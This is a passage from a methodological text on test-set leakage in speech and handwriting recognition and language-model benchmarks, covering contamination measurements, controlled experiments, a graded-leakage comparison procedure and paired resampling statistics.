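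For LibriSpeech, the researchers used the corpus's own records to identify the 210 books that the development and test sentences come from. They then searched the Pile's Gutenberg section for each book with MinHash, a method that quickly finds documents with much text in common. MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct pieces of text two documents share divided by the number that occur in either. The researchers checked candidates by hand and found that pairs above 0.7 were copies of the same book and pairs below it were not. The copies can differ slightly, as when one has "in coloured silks" and another has only "in silks".

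The matching books contain 6,873 of the 11,126 sentences (62%), and the share is close to two thirds in each of the four LibriSpeech evaluation sets.

A search of Wikipedia for the English sentences in Common Voice found 10,388 of 32,796 (32%) in articles whose titles also appear in the Pile. This count leaves out sentences whose wording had changed, such as "For over one hundred" for "For more than one hundred". It could also include a few sentences added to an article after the Pile's copy was made, because only the titles were compared with the Pile.

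Like the Pile, several other public training collections include Project Gutenberg, and the first Llama model was trained on each Gutenberg book twice on average. The *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), which ranks speech recognisers on several public test sets, says that it can't fully guarantee that a given model was not trained on them. The problem may be worse for smaller languages. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026), a study of West Frisian, points out that such languages have little text and that everyone reuses the same few sources, so a test sentence is more likely to be in the training data. For this reason, the researchers recorded a new test set from unpublished text.

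### Why released models gave no answer

A large overlap does not show that scores are inflated. The leaked LibriSpeech sentences contain about 300,000 tokens (words or word fragments), a millionth of the roughly 300 billion in the whole Pile.

Tseng and colleagues first looked for an effect in Pythia, a family of open language models that trained on the Pile. They measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts a text:

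perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(token | preceding tokens))

The sum runs over all tokens of the sentences, and N is the number of words. A lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability. If Pythia had retained something of the leaked books, their sentences should have a lower perplexity than the LibriSpeech sentences that were not in the Pile.

Pythia assigned slightly higher probability to the leaked sentences than to the others. But the leaked sentences might be easier to predict anyway, for instance because the books are written in a plainer style. To check this, the researchers trained simple n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it, on LibriSpeech's separate language-modelling text, which contains none of the development or test sentences. These models also assigned higher probability to the leaked sentences. The difference in Pythia could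 therefore come from the leak, from the sentences themselves or from both, and comparing perplexities on a released model can't separate these.

### Models trained with and without the books

They then trained their own pairs of models with the Pythia design. One model in each pair had the leaked books mixed at random into its training text, and the other did not. Both trained for the same number of steps, so the total amount of text was the same. The models had 1.4, 2.8 or 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and trained on between 15 and 60 billion tokens.

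This experiment used the 82 books missing from the Pile as its leaked books, because only those could be in one model's training data and not the other's. "Leaked" therefore now refers to LibriSpeech sentences that were not originally in the Pile.

In one pair, including the books lowered the perplexity of the leaked sentences from 126.34 to 123.84, which makes the average word about 2% more probable. The effect was greatest in the largest model. It did not shrink as the amount of other text grew from 15 to 60 billion tokens, even though the leaked books made up a smaller share of the total.

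Including the books twice had a larger effect. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on two copies of each book had a perplexity 4.74 lower than its uncontaminated counterpart on leaked sentences, and 0.81 lower on the other LibriSpeech sentences. The added books didn't contain those other sentences, so the 0.81 drop must have another cause. Subtracting it leaves 3.93, which is a better estimate of what the model retained from the leaked text.

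The contaminated models might also have improved just because they were trained on more old novels. To test this, the researchers trained another 1.4-billion-parameter model with 82 books from LibriSpeech's training set instead. Its perplexity fell by only 0.58 on the leaked sentences and 0.29 on the others, so extra training text from the genre explains only a small part of the effect.

### What happened to the error rates

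The researchers then built speech recognisers on top of these language models. A separate network, WavLM Large, turned the sound into numerical features, and a small connecting network converted them into input for the language model. They trained only the connecting network on speech and kept the language model frozen, so the speech training could not overwrite what the language model had retained from the books.

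The experiments used two kinds of recogniser. The plain version produced lower-case text without punctuation, like the standard LibriSpeech transcripts, and was trained on 960 hours of speech. The punctuated version was trained on 940 hours and produced normal written text, which is much closer to the language model's training text. Each figure is an average over five runs.

These are the WERs in per cent for the plain version with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. LibriSpeech has two development and two test sets, and "other" marks the harder recordings.

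| Set | Non-leaked, without → with books | Change | Leaked, without → with books | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dev-clean | 3.28 → 2.77 | −0.51 | 3.59 → 3.77 | +0.18 |
| dev-other | 7.39 → 7.01 | −0.38 | 6.51 → 5.93 | −0.58 |
| test-clean | 3.96 → 3.61 | −0.35 | 3.94 → 3.50 | −0.44 |
| test-other | 6.88 → 6.89 | +0.01 | 6.85 → 6.97 | +0.12 |

On the leaked sentences of test-clean, the WER fell by 0.44 points, which is 11% of all errors. Someone who saw only that column might put the fall down to leakage. But the WER also fell by 0.35 points on sentences that neither the added books nor the speech training had supplied. Something else evidently made this recogniser slightly better, perhaps chance differences between the two language models. Subtracting one change from the other removes whatever affected both groups of sentences equally:

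leakage effect ≈ (change on leaked sentences) − (change on non-leaked sentences)

For test-clean this gives −0.44 − (−0.35) = −0.09 points, so leakage can account for little of the fall. The next table shows the same subtraction for all four measures. A negative number means the leaked sentences improved more.

| Measure | dev-clean | dev-other | test-clean | test-other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, punctuated | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.018 | −0.014 |
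| Character error rate, punctuated | +0.04 | +0.17 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity, plain | +0.002 | −0.007 | −0.003 | +0.002 |
| WER, plain | +0.69 | −0.20 | −0.09 | +0.11 |

Only the perplexity of the punctuated version moves in the same direction on every set. The WER differences average +0.13 points, which would mean that leakage slightly raised WER, but they are more likely noise. The dev-clean difference is 0.69 points in the wrong direction, and noise that large would hide an effect of a tenth of a point.

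In the raw figures, both versions became more likely to produce leaked sentences, as Tseng and colleagues conclude. In the plain version, however, non-leaked sentences became more probable by about as much, so the evidence for an effect after adding speech comes mainly from the punctuated version.

The subtraction assumes that the added books don't affect the non-leaked sentences, but in the punctuated recogniser those sentences became slightly less probable on all four sets. Where this happens, the subtraction counts the harm to them as part of the benefit to the leaked sentences.

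### Why the probabilities moved and the errors didn't

A rise in the probability of the right sentence changes the WER only if another candidate would otherwise have won. The researchers suspect that the rises they found were too small to reorder the candidates in the search, and the size of the rises supports this. In the punctuated version, the average word of a leaked sentence became between 0.3% and 1.3% more probable. That makes a 20-word sentence between 7% and 30% more probable, so the right sentence could overtake the leading candidate only if it was already within that margin.

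The margin is even narrower in practice, because the closest competing candidates usually share most of their words with the correct sentence. If the two candidates are "we met Aird at the old mill" and "we met Bird at the old mill", the leak raises the probability of "at the old mill" in both, so only the increase in the surname's probability helps to decide between them.

The language model also adds little when the audio is clear. Without the audio, the perplexity of the leaked sentences was about 124. With it, perplexity was between 1.6 and 1.9 for the punctuated version and below 1.4 for the plain version, so nearly every word was already close to certain. A language model has more influence on noisy recordings or damaged manuscripts, where the same leak could change more words.

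The form of the leaked text may matter too. The plain recogniser had to produce lower-case text without punctuation, while the books had capitals and punctuation. *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models trained on text with deliberately inserted test items, had a similar mismatch. When the inserted questions were multiple-choice but the test had the model fill in a blank, inserting more copies lowered accuracy.

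A leaked novel gives a language model the names of its characters, so the total WER could hide a gain on names, as it could with a leaked list of names. Tseng and colleagues read through the errors of the two systems and saw no obvious difference, but they don't report a separate error rate for rare words, as Le and colleagues do with B-WER. Their result is good evidence that one copy of a book in the training text hardly affects the total WER on clearly read speech. It is much weaker evidence about surnames, poor recordings or models trained on the same text many times.

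### Test images in scene-text training sets

In scene-text recognition, the leak can include the image as well as its text. Union14M is a large collection of word images with a training part and a benchmark of seven subsets. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *SVTRv2* that about 6,500 benchmark items were also in Union14M's own training part. Two other training sets of real photographs, Real and REBU-Syn, contained far more of the benchmark. The paper's supplement gives the counts by subset, and the percentages here are shares of each subset.

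| Subset | Test items | In Union14M's training part | In Real | In REBU-Syn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curved text | 2,426 | 9 (0.4%) | 1,276 (52.6%) | 1,285 (53.0%) |
| Several orientations | 1,369 | 3 (0.2%) | 440 (32.1%) | 443 (32.4%) |
| Artistic lettering | 900 | 30 (3.3%) | 432 (48.0%) | 462 (51.3%) |
| Text without context | 779 | 37 (4.7%) | 326 (41.8%) | 363 (46.6%) |
| Salient text | 1,585 | 11 (0.7%) | 431 (27.2%) | 442 (27.9%) |
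| Several words | 829 | 96 (11.6%) | 193 (23.3%) | 289 (34.9%) |
| General | 400,000 | 6,401 (1.6%) | 254,174 (63.5%) | 260,575 (65.1%) |

The total of 6,500 is a poor measure of the effect on the score, because almost all of those items are in the General subset. The benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average of the seven subset scores, so each of the 829 multi-word items counts nearly 500 times as much as a General item. Averaged across the subsets in the same way, the overlap is 3.2% for Union14M's own training part, 41% for Real and 44% for REBU-Syn.

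These shares limit how much the leaked items can directly raise the overall score. If a recogniser would otherwise misread 20% of them and training on them makes it read them all correctly, the score rises by about 0.6 points with Union14M's training part, 8 points with Real and 9 points with REBU-Syn. The real effect is unknown, because networks don't memorise every training image and the overlapping images may be easier or harder than average. But the leak within Union14M probably made little difference to its overall scores. A model trained on Real or REBU-Syn should not be compared on this benchmark with one that wasn't.

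Du and colleagues removed the overlapping items from Union14M's training part and retrained their own method and 24 existing ones on the rest. They also standardised the number of passes through the data, the image size and the artificial distortions added during training, and tuned other settings for each method. Accuracy improved by 5 to 10 points for most methods. MAERec, for example, went from 78.6% to 85.2%.

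Removing leaked test items should lower a score or leave it unchanged. The improvement came from the training settings, as the researchers say, and it hides any drop caused by the filtering. The new scores are a fairer basis for comparing methods, but they do not isolate the effect of leakage. Measuring that effect would require training the same method with the same settings on both the filtered and the unfiltered data.

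### How quickly a language model forgets test items

Research on language-model benchmarks has measured in more detail how the effect depends on the number of copies and the amount of other training text. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into the training text of small models, repeating some more often than others. They held out 10,000 questions for comparison and removed near-duplicates, because training on a close variant of a held-out question would invalidate the comparison.

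The table gives accuracy in per cent. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, as a 2022 study of the Chinchilla model recommended.

| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

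Four copies of the test text in the training data raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by about 16. With 144 copies, model size no longer mattered, because even the smallest model had learned nearly all the answers.

The gain faded when training continued on fresh text. In one experiment, the 124-million-parameter model saw the test questions when it had read between one and two times the recommended amount of text. By the time it had read seven times the recommended amount, it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. When training repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text, part of the gain remained.

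The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Inserting four copies of four benchmarks partway through its training raised accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had gone, leaving about 2 points. The effect of a leak therefore depends on its timing as well as its size. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a set of English and French models, reports that leaking full test sets late in training substantially affected the final scores.

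This seems to contradict Tseng and colleagues, who found no dilution between 15 and 60 billion tokens. But 60 billion tokens is only about twice the recommended amount for their smallest model, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model in their recognisers was trained on about a fifth of its recommended amount. Bordt and colleagues found that at twice the recommended amount, 12 copies spread through the text still added 18 points to their smallest model's score. The effect disappeared by fifteen times the recommended amount. Commercial models are often trained on well over ten times the recommended amount, so a single old copy of an audiobook text may leave very little trace in them. But they are also much larger, and their training text probably contains many copies of popular books.

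### Probabilities change before answers do

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, studied tests where the model writes out an answer instead of choosing one, which is closer to recognition because recognition also produces text. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems.

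One copy in the training material made the reference solutions much more probable. For nearly all the models, it brought the prediction error on these solutions below the researchers' estimate of the lowest error that unlimited training on uncontaminated text could reach. But the share of problems solved stayed near zero with up to 10 copies, then rose steeply at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, the gain disappeared.

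The gap between probabilities and answers resembles the one in the speech experiment, although the cause is partly different. A language model reproducing a memorised solution has to get hundreds of tokens right in a row with nothing to correct its mistakes. A recogniser has the sound or image to guide it at every word, so far fewer copies of the leaked text could be enough to help. Each copy would probably also help less, because the recogniser gets most words right without it.

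On multiple-choice tests, one copy of a test item in the training text can be enough to raise accuracy. *Hubble* reports higher accuracy on three benchmarks after a single insertion, with little or no improvement on test items that had not leaked.

### A contaminated coding benchmark

These experiments used small models, so they don't show what happens in the largest ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a case among leading models of the time. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming problems from public software projects, each with a human-written fix and a set of automatic checks. The projects and their release notes are online, where model developers collect training data.

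OpenAI had one model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details the questions had not supplied. All three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem statement for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than the problem's ID.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required an "edit_only" parameter that the problem statement didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter might have been added in a later release of the software. The model had used knowledge from its training text that nobody could have worked out from the problem. Similarly, when a handwritten letter is too smudged to show how an unfamiliar surname is spelled, a recogniser whose training text included that letter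 has an advantage that doesn't come from reading handwriting better.

Those 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, so leakage on this scale could change a score by as much as half a year of apparent progress. The actual inflation is unknown, because OpenAI did not establish that the model solved all 31 through leaked knowledge and had no uncontaminated copy of the model for comparison. OpenAI also found faulty checks or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed, a separate defect that makes scores too low. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but has since estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

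Contamination can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines reports that Qwen2.5, a family of language models, improved at mathematics even when training rewarded random or wrong answers. Other model families seldom showed these gains, and the study found signs that Qwen2.5's training text already contained the test problems. The study therefore used newly generated arithmetic problems for its own tests. Speech recognition researchers would make the same mistake if they attributed an improvement to a new way of connecting a language model to the audio when it came from the books in the model's training text.

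## Comparing the same system at several levels of leakage

A graded-leakage comparison runs one recogniser several times on the same test, giving it a different, defined amount of test information each time and changing nothing else. The differences between the runs show how much of a low error rate comes from the word list. Comparing results from two published papers rarely shows this. If one group reports 8% with a list of test words and another reports 14% with a dictionary, their networks, training data and scoring rules probably differ too. The baseline and topline of the 2003 segmentation contest were a two-level comparison of this kind.

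### Six levels

| Level | Word list | Main change from the level before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | General dictionary compiled without the test | Implausible spellings drop out |
| 2 | Words of the training transcripts | The list fits the material better but may have more gaps |
| 3 | Training words and all test words | The missing words become reachable |
| 4 | Test words only | Most competing words drop out |
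| 5 | A separate list for each item | Words from other items drop out |

Test information first reaches the system at level 3, and any of levels 0 to 2 may give the lowest WER of the three. If the finished product would use a general dictionary, the experimenter should also test the system with that dictionary plus the test words it lacks. The difference from level 1 is then the effect of the leak on the system people would use. At level 5, it helps to draw the distractors from the rest of the test, because each item's list is then a subset of the level 4 list and differs from it only in length.

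Results with leakage are hard to interpret unless the levels without leakage are reported too. *Candidate Fusion* (2019), a paper on handwritten words, replaced each output with the closest entry in one of three lexicons: a general English list plus the test words, all words in the dataset, or the test words alone. All three contain every test word. The paper also gives results without a lexicon, so a reader can see that the lexicons helped, but not how much an ordinary dictionary would have helped.

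### Procedure

1. Write down the levels, the main comparisons and the scoring rules before running anything on the test.
2. Train the recogniser once and save its output for every test item. The search can then use each word list on identical probabilities.
3. Build all the lists with the same rules for capitals, hyphens and apostrophes, and record the size and coverage of each. Otherwise a word may count as missing only because of its apostrophe.
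4. Tune the search on separate data, by the same method at every level.
5. Run every level on every item, and save the number of errors for each item as well as the total.
6. Report all the levels, including any that turned out badly.

Reporting only two levels of leakage can mislead, because a longer list can raise accuracy at one size and lower it at another. In the Manchu experiments, overall accuracy rose with 250,000 added candidates and fell with all 510,000. If the researchers had published only one of these runs next to the baseline, they could have shown that a larger lexicon helps or that it hurts, depending on the run they chose.

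### Controls

The search has its own settings, such as the language model's weight λ. A weight that suits a dictionary of 200,000 words may suit a list of 800 badly, so using one value throughout can favour one level. Tuning the weight on the test items is worse, because it adds a second leak. It is better to tune each level on development data, with a word list built in the same way as the test list. For level 4, that list contains the words of the development transcripts. Yu and colleagues chose the fallback threshold and the language model's weight on validation data alone. In their experiments, keeping 10, 50 or 100 candidates at each step of the search changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so the larger lexicons are unlikely to have done worse because the search dropped the right word too early.

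Adding 300 missing test words to a lexicon changes both its coverage and its size. To separate the two effects, the experimenter also runs the original lexicon with 300 random words that don't occur in the test but match the missing words in length and rarity. If the WER falls with the test words but not with the random ones, the cause is coverage. Several random sets are better than one, because a single set may contain an unusual number of words that resemble test words. At level 4, the experimenter instead pads the test-word list with random words to 1,000, 10,000 and then 100,000 entries. Coverage stays at 100%, so any rise in the WER is due to competition from the added words. The lexicons of Collobert and colleagues can't be used to separate the two effects, because their coverage and size grew together.

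A third control measures the effect of leaking only the list of test words. A language model built from the test text also reflects how often each word occurs and which words precede it. To exclude this information, the experimenter keeps the old language model and gives all the new words the same probability. Braun and colleagues did this for English and German. They replaced their language model's symbol for unknown words with the full list of test words missing from the lexicon, and gave each new word the symbol's probability in that context, multiplied by 0.1. The recogniser could then output "firefox", but the language model gave it no higher probability than any other new word, even if it was more common in the test.

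They also tried a weaker leak, giving the recogniser a model of the missing words' typical sound sequences instead of the words themselves. A separate program then turned the recognised sounds into letters. For comparison, they built the same kind of model from rare words already in the lexicon, which leaks nothing. The table gives the WER in per cent.

| System | Information about the missing words | English | German |
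|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | None | 36.3 | 29.9 |
| Whole words | None, sound model from other rare words | 35.9 | 26.9 |
| Whole words | Their sound sequences | 35.4 | 25.6 |
| Whole words | The words themselves | 24.3 | 12.0 |
| Word fragments | None | 37.2 | 25.2 |
| Word fragments | The words themselves | 29.4 | 14.8 |

Leaking the words themselves lowered the whole-word system's WER by 12 points in English and 18 in German, even without information about their frequencies. Leaking only the sound sequences improved on the sound model without a leak by 0.5 and 1.3 points, respectively. The full gains may also be slightly too large because Braun and colleagues may have chosen the factor of 0.1 on the test set, which would be a second leak. They found the factor by experiment, and it improved results by roughly 10%, but they describe only a training set and a test set.

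The last control is the part of the test set that the leak should not affect. When the experimenter adds missing words to a lexicon, this part is the utterances whose words were all listed already. *Who Needs Words?* (2019), a study of speech recognition without a lexicon, divides LibriSpeech this way. Only 176 of the 2,620 clear test recordings and 247 of the 2,939 harder ones contain a word missing from its lexicon. Adding the missing words should lower the WER on the recordings that contain them and leave the others almost unchanged. If the others improve by half a point, the experimenter has probably changed a setting or a scoring rule by accident.

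Scoring the two groups separately also shows how a system without a lexicon handles the missing words. In *Who Needs Words?*, the best such system on the clear recordings recognised 33% of the missing words' occurrences, and the best on the harder recordings recognised 13.5%. Missing words are therefore sometimes recognised at level 0, whereas at level 1 they are always errors.

Level 4 has no such untouched group, because cutting the list down to the test words removes competitors for every utterance. Repeating level 1 after all the other runs is a partial substitute. If the recogniser is frozen, the repeat should produce exactly the same errors.

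### A realistic level without leakage

The measured effect of leakage depends on the leak-free run used for comparison, which researchers often make unrealistic. To get enough OOV words, many keep only the 10,000 or so most frequent words in the lexicon and treat all others as unknown. Braun and colleagues object that many words outside the top 10,000 are still fairly common, so related words appear many times in the training text of a system that works with word fragments. If an experimenter deletes "gardeners", the training text still contains "garden", "gardener" and "gardening", and the system can easily assemble the missing form from them. A surname like Aird has no such related words. Programs that guess a pronunciation from the spelling also do better on ordinary words than on truly new ones.

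A test that deletes ordinary words from the lexicon makes fragment-based systems look better at new words than they are, and so understates how much a leaked list would help them. It overstates the benefit for a whole-word system, because the deletions leave far more gaps for the leaked list to fill than a real lexicon has.

Braun and colleagues started from two large vocabularies, the 200,000-word LibriSpeech lexicon for English and the 200,000 most frequent words in European Parliament proceedings for German. For the test sets, they selected Common Voice utterances with at least one word outside the vocabulary, which gave 2.5 hours of English speech and 3 hours of German. They trained on the remaining utterances, excluding speakers who also appeared in the test set. The most frequent missing English words were "firefox", "website" and "nudism", while the German ones were mostly compounds.

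These missing words are real gaps in a large lexicon, but the test is not typical because every utterance contains one. As a result, 12.2% of the English words and 13.6% of the German words are OOV, compared with about 0.5% in LibriSpeech with a lexicon of the same size. The English list removed about one error for each missing word. At that rate, the same kind of leak would lower the WER by only about half a point in a test with 0.5% OOV words. The English lexicon also comes from old books. A product for present-day speech would use a dictionary that includes "website", so the run without leakage overstates the error rate for such a product.

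The Manchu test is unrepresentative in a similar way. Yu and colleagues divided their data by word, so only 0.8% of the test images show a word from the training set, whereas a new document from the same archive would repeat many of those words. But all four of their source collections appear in both training and test, so the recogniser had already been trained on the same print and handwriting. Dividing the data by document, and using a dictionary completed before anyone transcribed the test documents, would better measure how well the system would read an archive's next box of documents.

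### Paired differences and resampling

Since every level uses the same items, the experimenter can compare the errors item by item. An utterance with loud background noise has many errors at every level, and this shared difficulty cancels when one count is subtracted from the other. For the WER, the difference between two levels is

ΔWER = Σ (errors with the leak − errors without it) / Σ reference words

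where both sums run over all utterances. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how much pairing helps when the score is an average over items:

SE_paired = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 · r · SE₁ · SE₂)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, which measure how much each would vary between samples of items, and r is the correlation between the item scores. Suppose a system scores 14.0% without a leak and 12.5% with one, each with a standard error of 1 point. The separate 95% intervals, about 12.0 to 16.0 and 10.5 to 14.5, overlap so much that the difference looks like chance. But if the item scores correlate at 0.95, which is plausible for one recogniser with two similar lists, the standard error of the difference is only 0.32 points. The 95% interval for the 1.5-point improvement is then 0.9 to 2.1.

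Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor test for a difference, even when the samples are unrelated. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives the example of two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though a direct test of the difference gives P = 0.03.

These intervals are too narrow when items are related, as they often are. A recogniser that handles someone's accent poorly will make errors in all of that person's utterances, so 100 utterances from one speaker carry less information than 100 from different speakers. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, address this by resampling whole speakers or conversations. If the test has 40 speakers, the program draws 40 at random, allowing repeats, and takes all of their utterances with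 the error counts from both runs. It computes ΔWER for this sample and repeats the draw, typically 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of these values form the interval.

In their simulation, 3,000 utterances came in groups of 30, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group. Resampling single utterances gave 95% intervals that contained the true difference only 54% of the time, while resampling whole groups achieved 95%. On real recordings of meetings, one system beat another by 1.80 points. Resampling single utterances gave an interval of 1.67 to 1.94 points for this gain, while treating each speaker in each meeting as a group gave 1.51 to 2.09.

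For a leaked lexicon, the word itself can be the right group to resample. If "Aird" occurs in 20 word images, adding it to the lexicon can help with all 20. Yu and colleagues therefore resampled the 792 different words in their test and kept all images of a word together. On an early model, their fallback method improved accuracy over all images by 3.0 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 5.4. That interval is 4.1 points wide, whereas treating the 5,389 images as independent would give one about 2.7 points wide, even without pairing. For running text, the groups should be speakers, writers or documents. If the same few missing words recur across many documents, it is sensible to resample by word too and report the wider interval.

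This method needs a reasonable number of groups. Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2023), in *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, trained recognisers for languages with little data and held out one speaker at a time. The WER varied across held-out speakers by 13 points for Iban and 55 points for Fongbe. Resampling a test set of three speakers can't show how accurately the system would recognise a new one. Experimenters with so few speakers should repeat the whole comparison with different speakers held out.

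Six levels also allow 15 pairwise comparisons, and when there is no effect, about one in 20 tests still gives a "significant" result. Naming the main comparisons in advance reduces this risk. Yu and colleagues used Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

### Two systems at four levels

The numbers in this example are invented. Two systems transcribe the same 40 handwritten letters, which contain 2,000 words in total. When System A has a word list, it can output only words on that list. System B raises the scores of listed words but can still output others. The general dictionary lacks 80 of the words in the letters. The table gives WERs in per cent, and the last column gives 95% intervals from resampling the letters.

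| Word list | System A | System B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 17.0 | +7.0 (5.2 to 8.8) |
| General dictionary | 16.5 | 14.5 | +2.0 (0.7 to 3.3) |
| Dictionary and the 80 missing words | 12.0 | 13.0 | −1.0 (−2.2 to 0.2) |
| Test words only | 7.0 | 11.0 | −4.0 (−5.4 to −2.6) |

An archive with more letters to transcribe should choose system B, which makes fewer errors with the general dictionary. A paper that reported only the last row would make system A look better. A's advantage would look even larger if someone compared its 7.0% with a published 14.5% for B, since A would then appear to make less than half as many errors.

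Adding the 80 missing words removed 90 of A's errors but only 30 of B's, because B could already spell some of those words letter by letter. When the experimenters added 80 random words to the dictionary instead, as a control, A's WER rose to 16.6% and B's stayed the same, so the earlier gain came from covering the missing words. Cutting the list to the test words then removed another 100 of A's errors and 40 of B's.

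The interval in the third row includes zero, so it is unclear which system is better with the missing words added. The change of rank between the second and fourth rows is much clearer, because both intervals exclude zero and the signs are opposite. The experimenters could also resample the change in the gap between the systems, which is 6.0 points from the second row to the fourth.

Real systems have also swapped ranks, as two did in the ICDAR 2015 contest. In Braun and colleagues' German results, the fragment-based system beat the whole-word system by 4.7 points without the leaked list but lost by 2.8 points with it.

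### Leaked test sets in translation training

The same design works for training data, but each leakage level needs its own training run. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, applied it to machine translation, using language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained both on 325 billion tokens, mostly web text, with 5% translated sentence pairs. They leaked the 2023 test set of WMT, an annual translation contest.

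They first looked for test sentences already in the training text. A test item counted as contaminated if one continuous match covered more than 70% of the original sentence or of its translation. This applied to about 10% of the items, and the researchers removed those from the tests. They then trained a baseline without any planted leak. The leaked versions varied in three ways:

- Content: the original sentences alone, the translations alone, or both together in the format of the test.
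- Copies: 1, 10 or 100.
- Timing: after 30%, 60% or 90% of training, or spread evenly between 30% and 90%.

Each leaked version was trained from a saved state of the baseline on the same data, except that leaked items replaced some of it. This cut total computation by more than half and removed much of the chance variation between runs, since the models shared most of their training.

The score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. The largest gains were about 9 points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger one. On average, leaking complete pairs helped the larger model 2.5 times as much as the smaller one.

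Leaked sentence pairs are also good training material, so some of the gain could be a real improvement in translation. Kocyigit and colleagues checked this with the 2024 contest's test set, which they had not leaked. The table gives BLEU scores for English to German, with complete pairs leaked 90% of the way through training.

| Copies | 1 billion, leaked 2023 test | 1 billion, 2024 test | 8 billion, leaked 2023 test | 8 billion, 2024 test |
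|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.71 | 17.39 | 30.95 | 24.01 |
| 1 | 23.37 | 18.43 | 34.34 | 25.13 |
| 10 | 25.60 | 18.64 | 40.64 | 25.87 |
| 100 | 28.70 | 19.19 | 47.55 | 26.14 |

With one copy, the larger model gained 3.4 points on the leaked test and 1.1 on the 2024 test, so leakage accounts for about 2.3 points. For the smaller model, almost two thirds of the one-copy gain also appeared on the 2024 test. With 100 copies, the larger model gained 16.6 points on the leaked test and only 2.1 on the 2024 test, so nearly all of the gain came from leakage. The subtraction is approximate because the two tests contain different texts and, as Kocyigit and colleagues point out, a BLEU point doesn't mean the same change in quality at every score.

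Leaking only one side had small and inconsistent effects, even with 100 copies. Leaking the translations alone is the closest parallel to leaking transcripts into a recogniser's language model. The result fits the LibriSpeech experiment, where leaked books hardly changed the WER. Leaking both sides as unpaired text had more effect than leaking the translations alone, but less than leaking complete pairs.

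The score also depended on when the copies appeared in training. For German to English, 100 copies early in training raised the larger model's score to about 70, but it fell to about 40 over the next 100,000 steps. Late copies raised the score less at first but left it higher at the end. Spreading the copies evenly usually gave the highest final score and is also the most realistic case, because developers normally shuffle their training text.

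The leak did little to raise BLEU for languages the model couldn't already translate. No Acehnese, Wolof or Yoruba was deliberately included in the training text, and even 100 copies of the test pairs left BLEU below 2 for all three.

Each condition ran only once, with one starting point and one order of the data. Scores for single language pairs also fluctuated during training, so a one-point difference in one pair means little. Resampling the test items does not capture this variation. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on auditing benchmarks, notes that its own intervals reflect differences between training runs only where it repeated a run. It advises researchers to state in advance how many runs they will do and to report them all.

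Other studies have balanced compute and control differently. Schaeffer and colleagues trained a separate model for each number of copies, which keeps the levels from affecting each other but took so much compute that they stopped at 344 million parameters. Bordt and colleagues reached 1.6 billion parameters by leaking different groups of questions at different rates in a single run, which only works if training on one question doesn't help the model answer another.

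*Hubble* also varies leakage within one run, inserting from 0 to 256 copies of each item. It assigns the number of copies at random, so the repeated items are no simpler on average than the others. It trains three more models, each with only one kind of inserted text, to check whether the different kinds interfere with each other.

Comparing lexicons takes far less computation than any of these, because only the search has to run again. That usually leaves enough computing time to train another two or three recognisers from different random starting points, as Yu and colleagues did, to check whether the pattern depends on one particular network.

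### Leakage that every level shares

A graded-leakage comparison measures only the leakage that the experimenter adds. If a recogniser uses a language model whose pretraining data included the test transcripts, that leakage is present at every level, even level 0. The error rate without a word list is then already too low, and the lists may seem to help less than they would with a model trained without the transcripts. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the lists make no difference or that the model had already learned the words from the transcripts.

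Starting from an openly documented model doesn't remove the problem. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) adds test questions to the further training of a small Pythia model. It calls the starting model clean, with the caveat that it had been trained on the Pile. Kocyigit and colleagues could search their whole training text, but their 70% threshold missed shorter matches. It also flagged common sentences, such as "For more information see our Privacy Policy", where a match is weak evidence that the test leaked.

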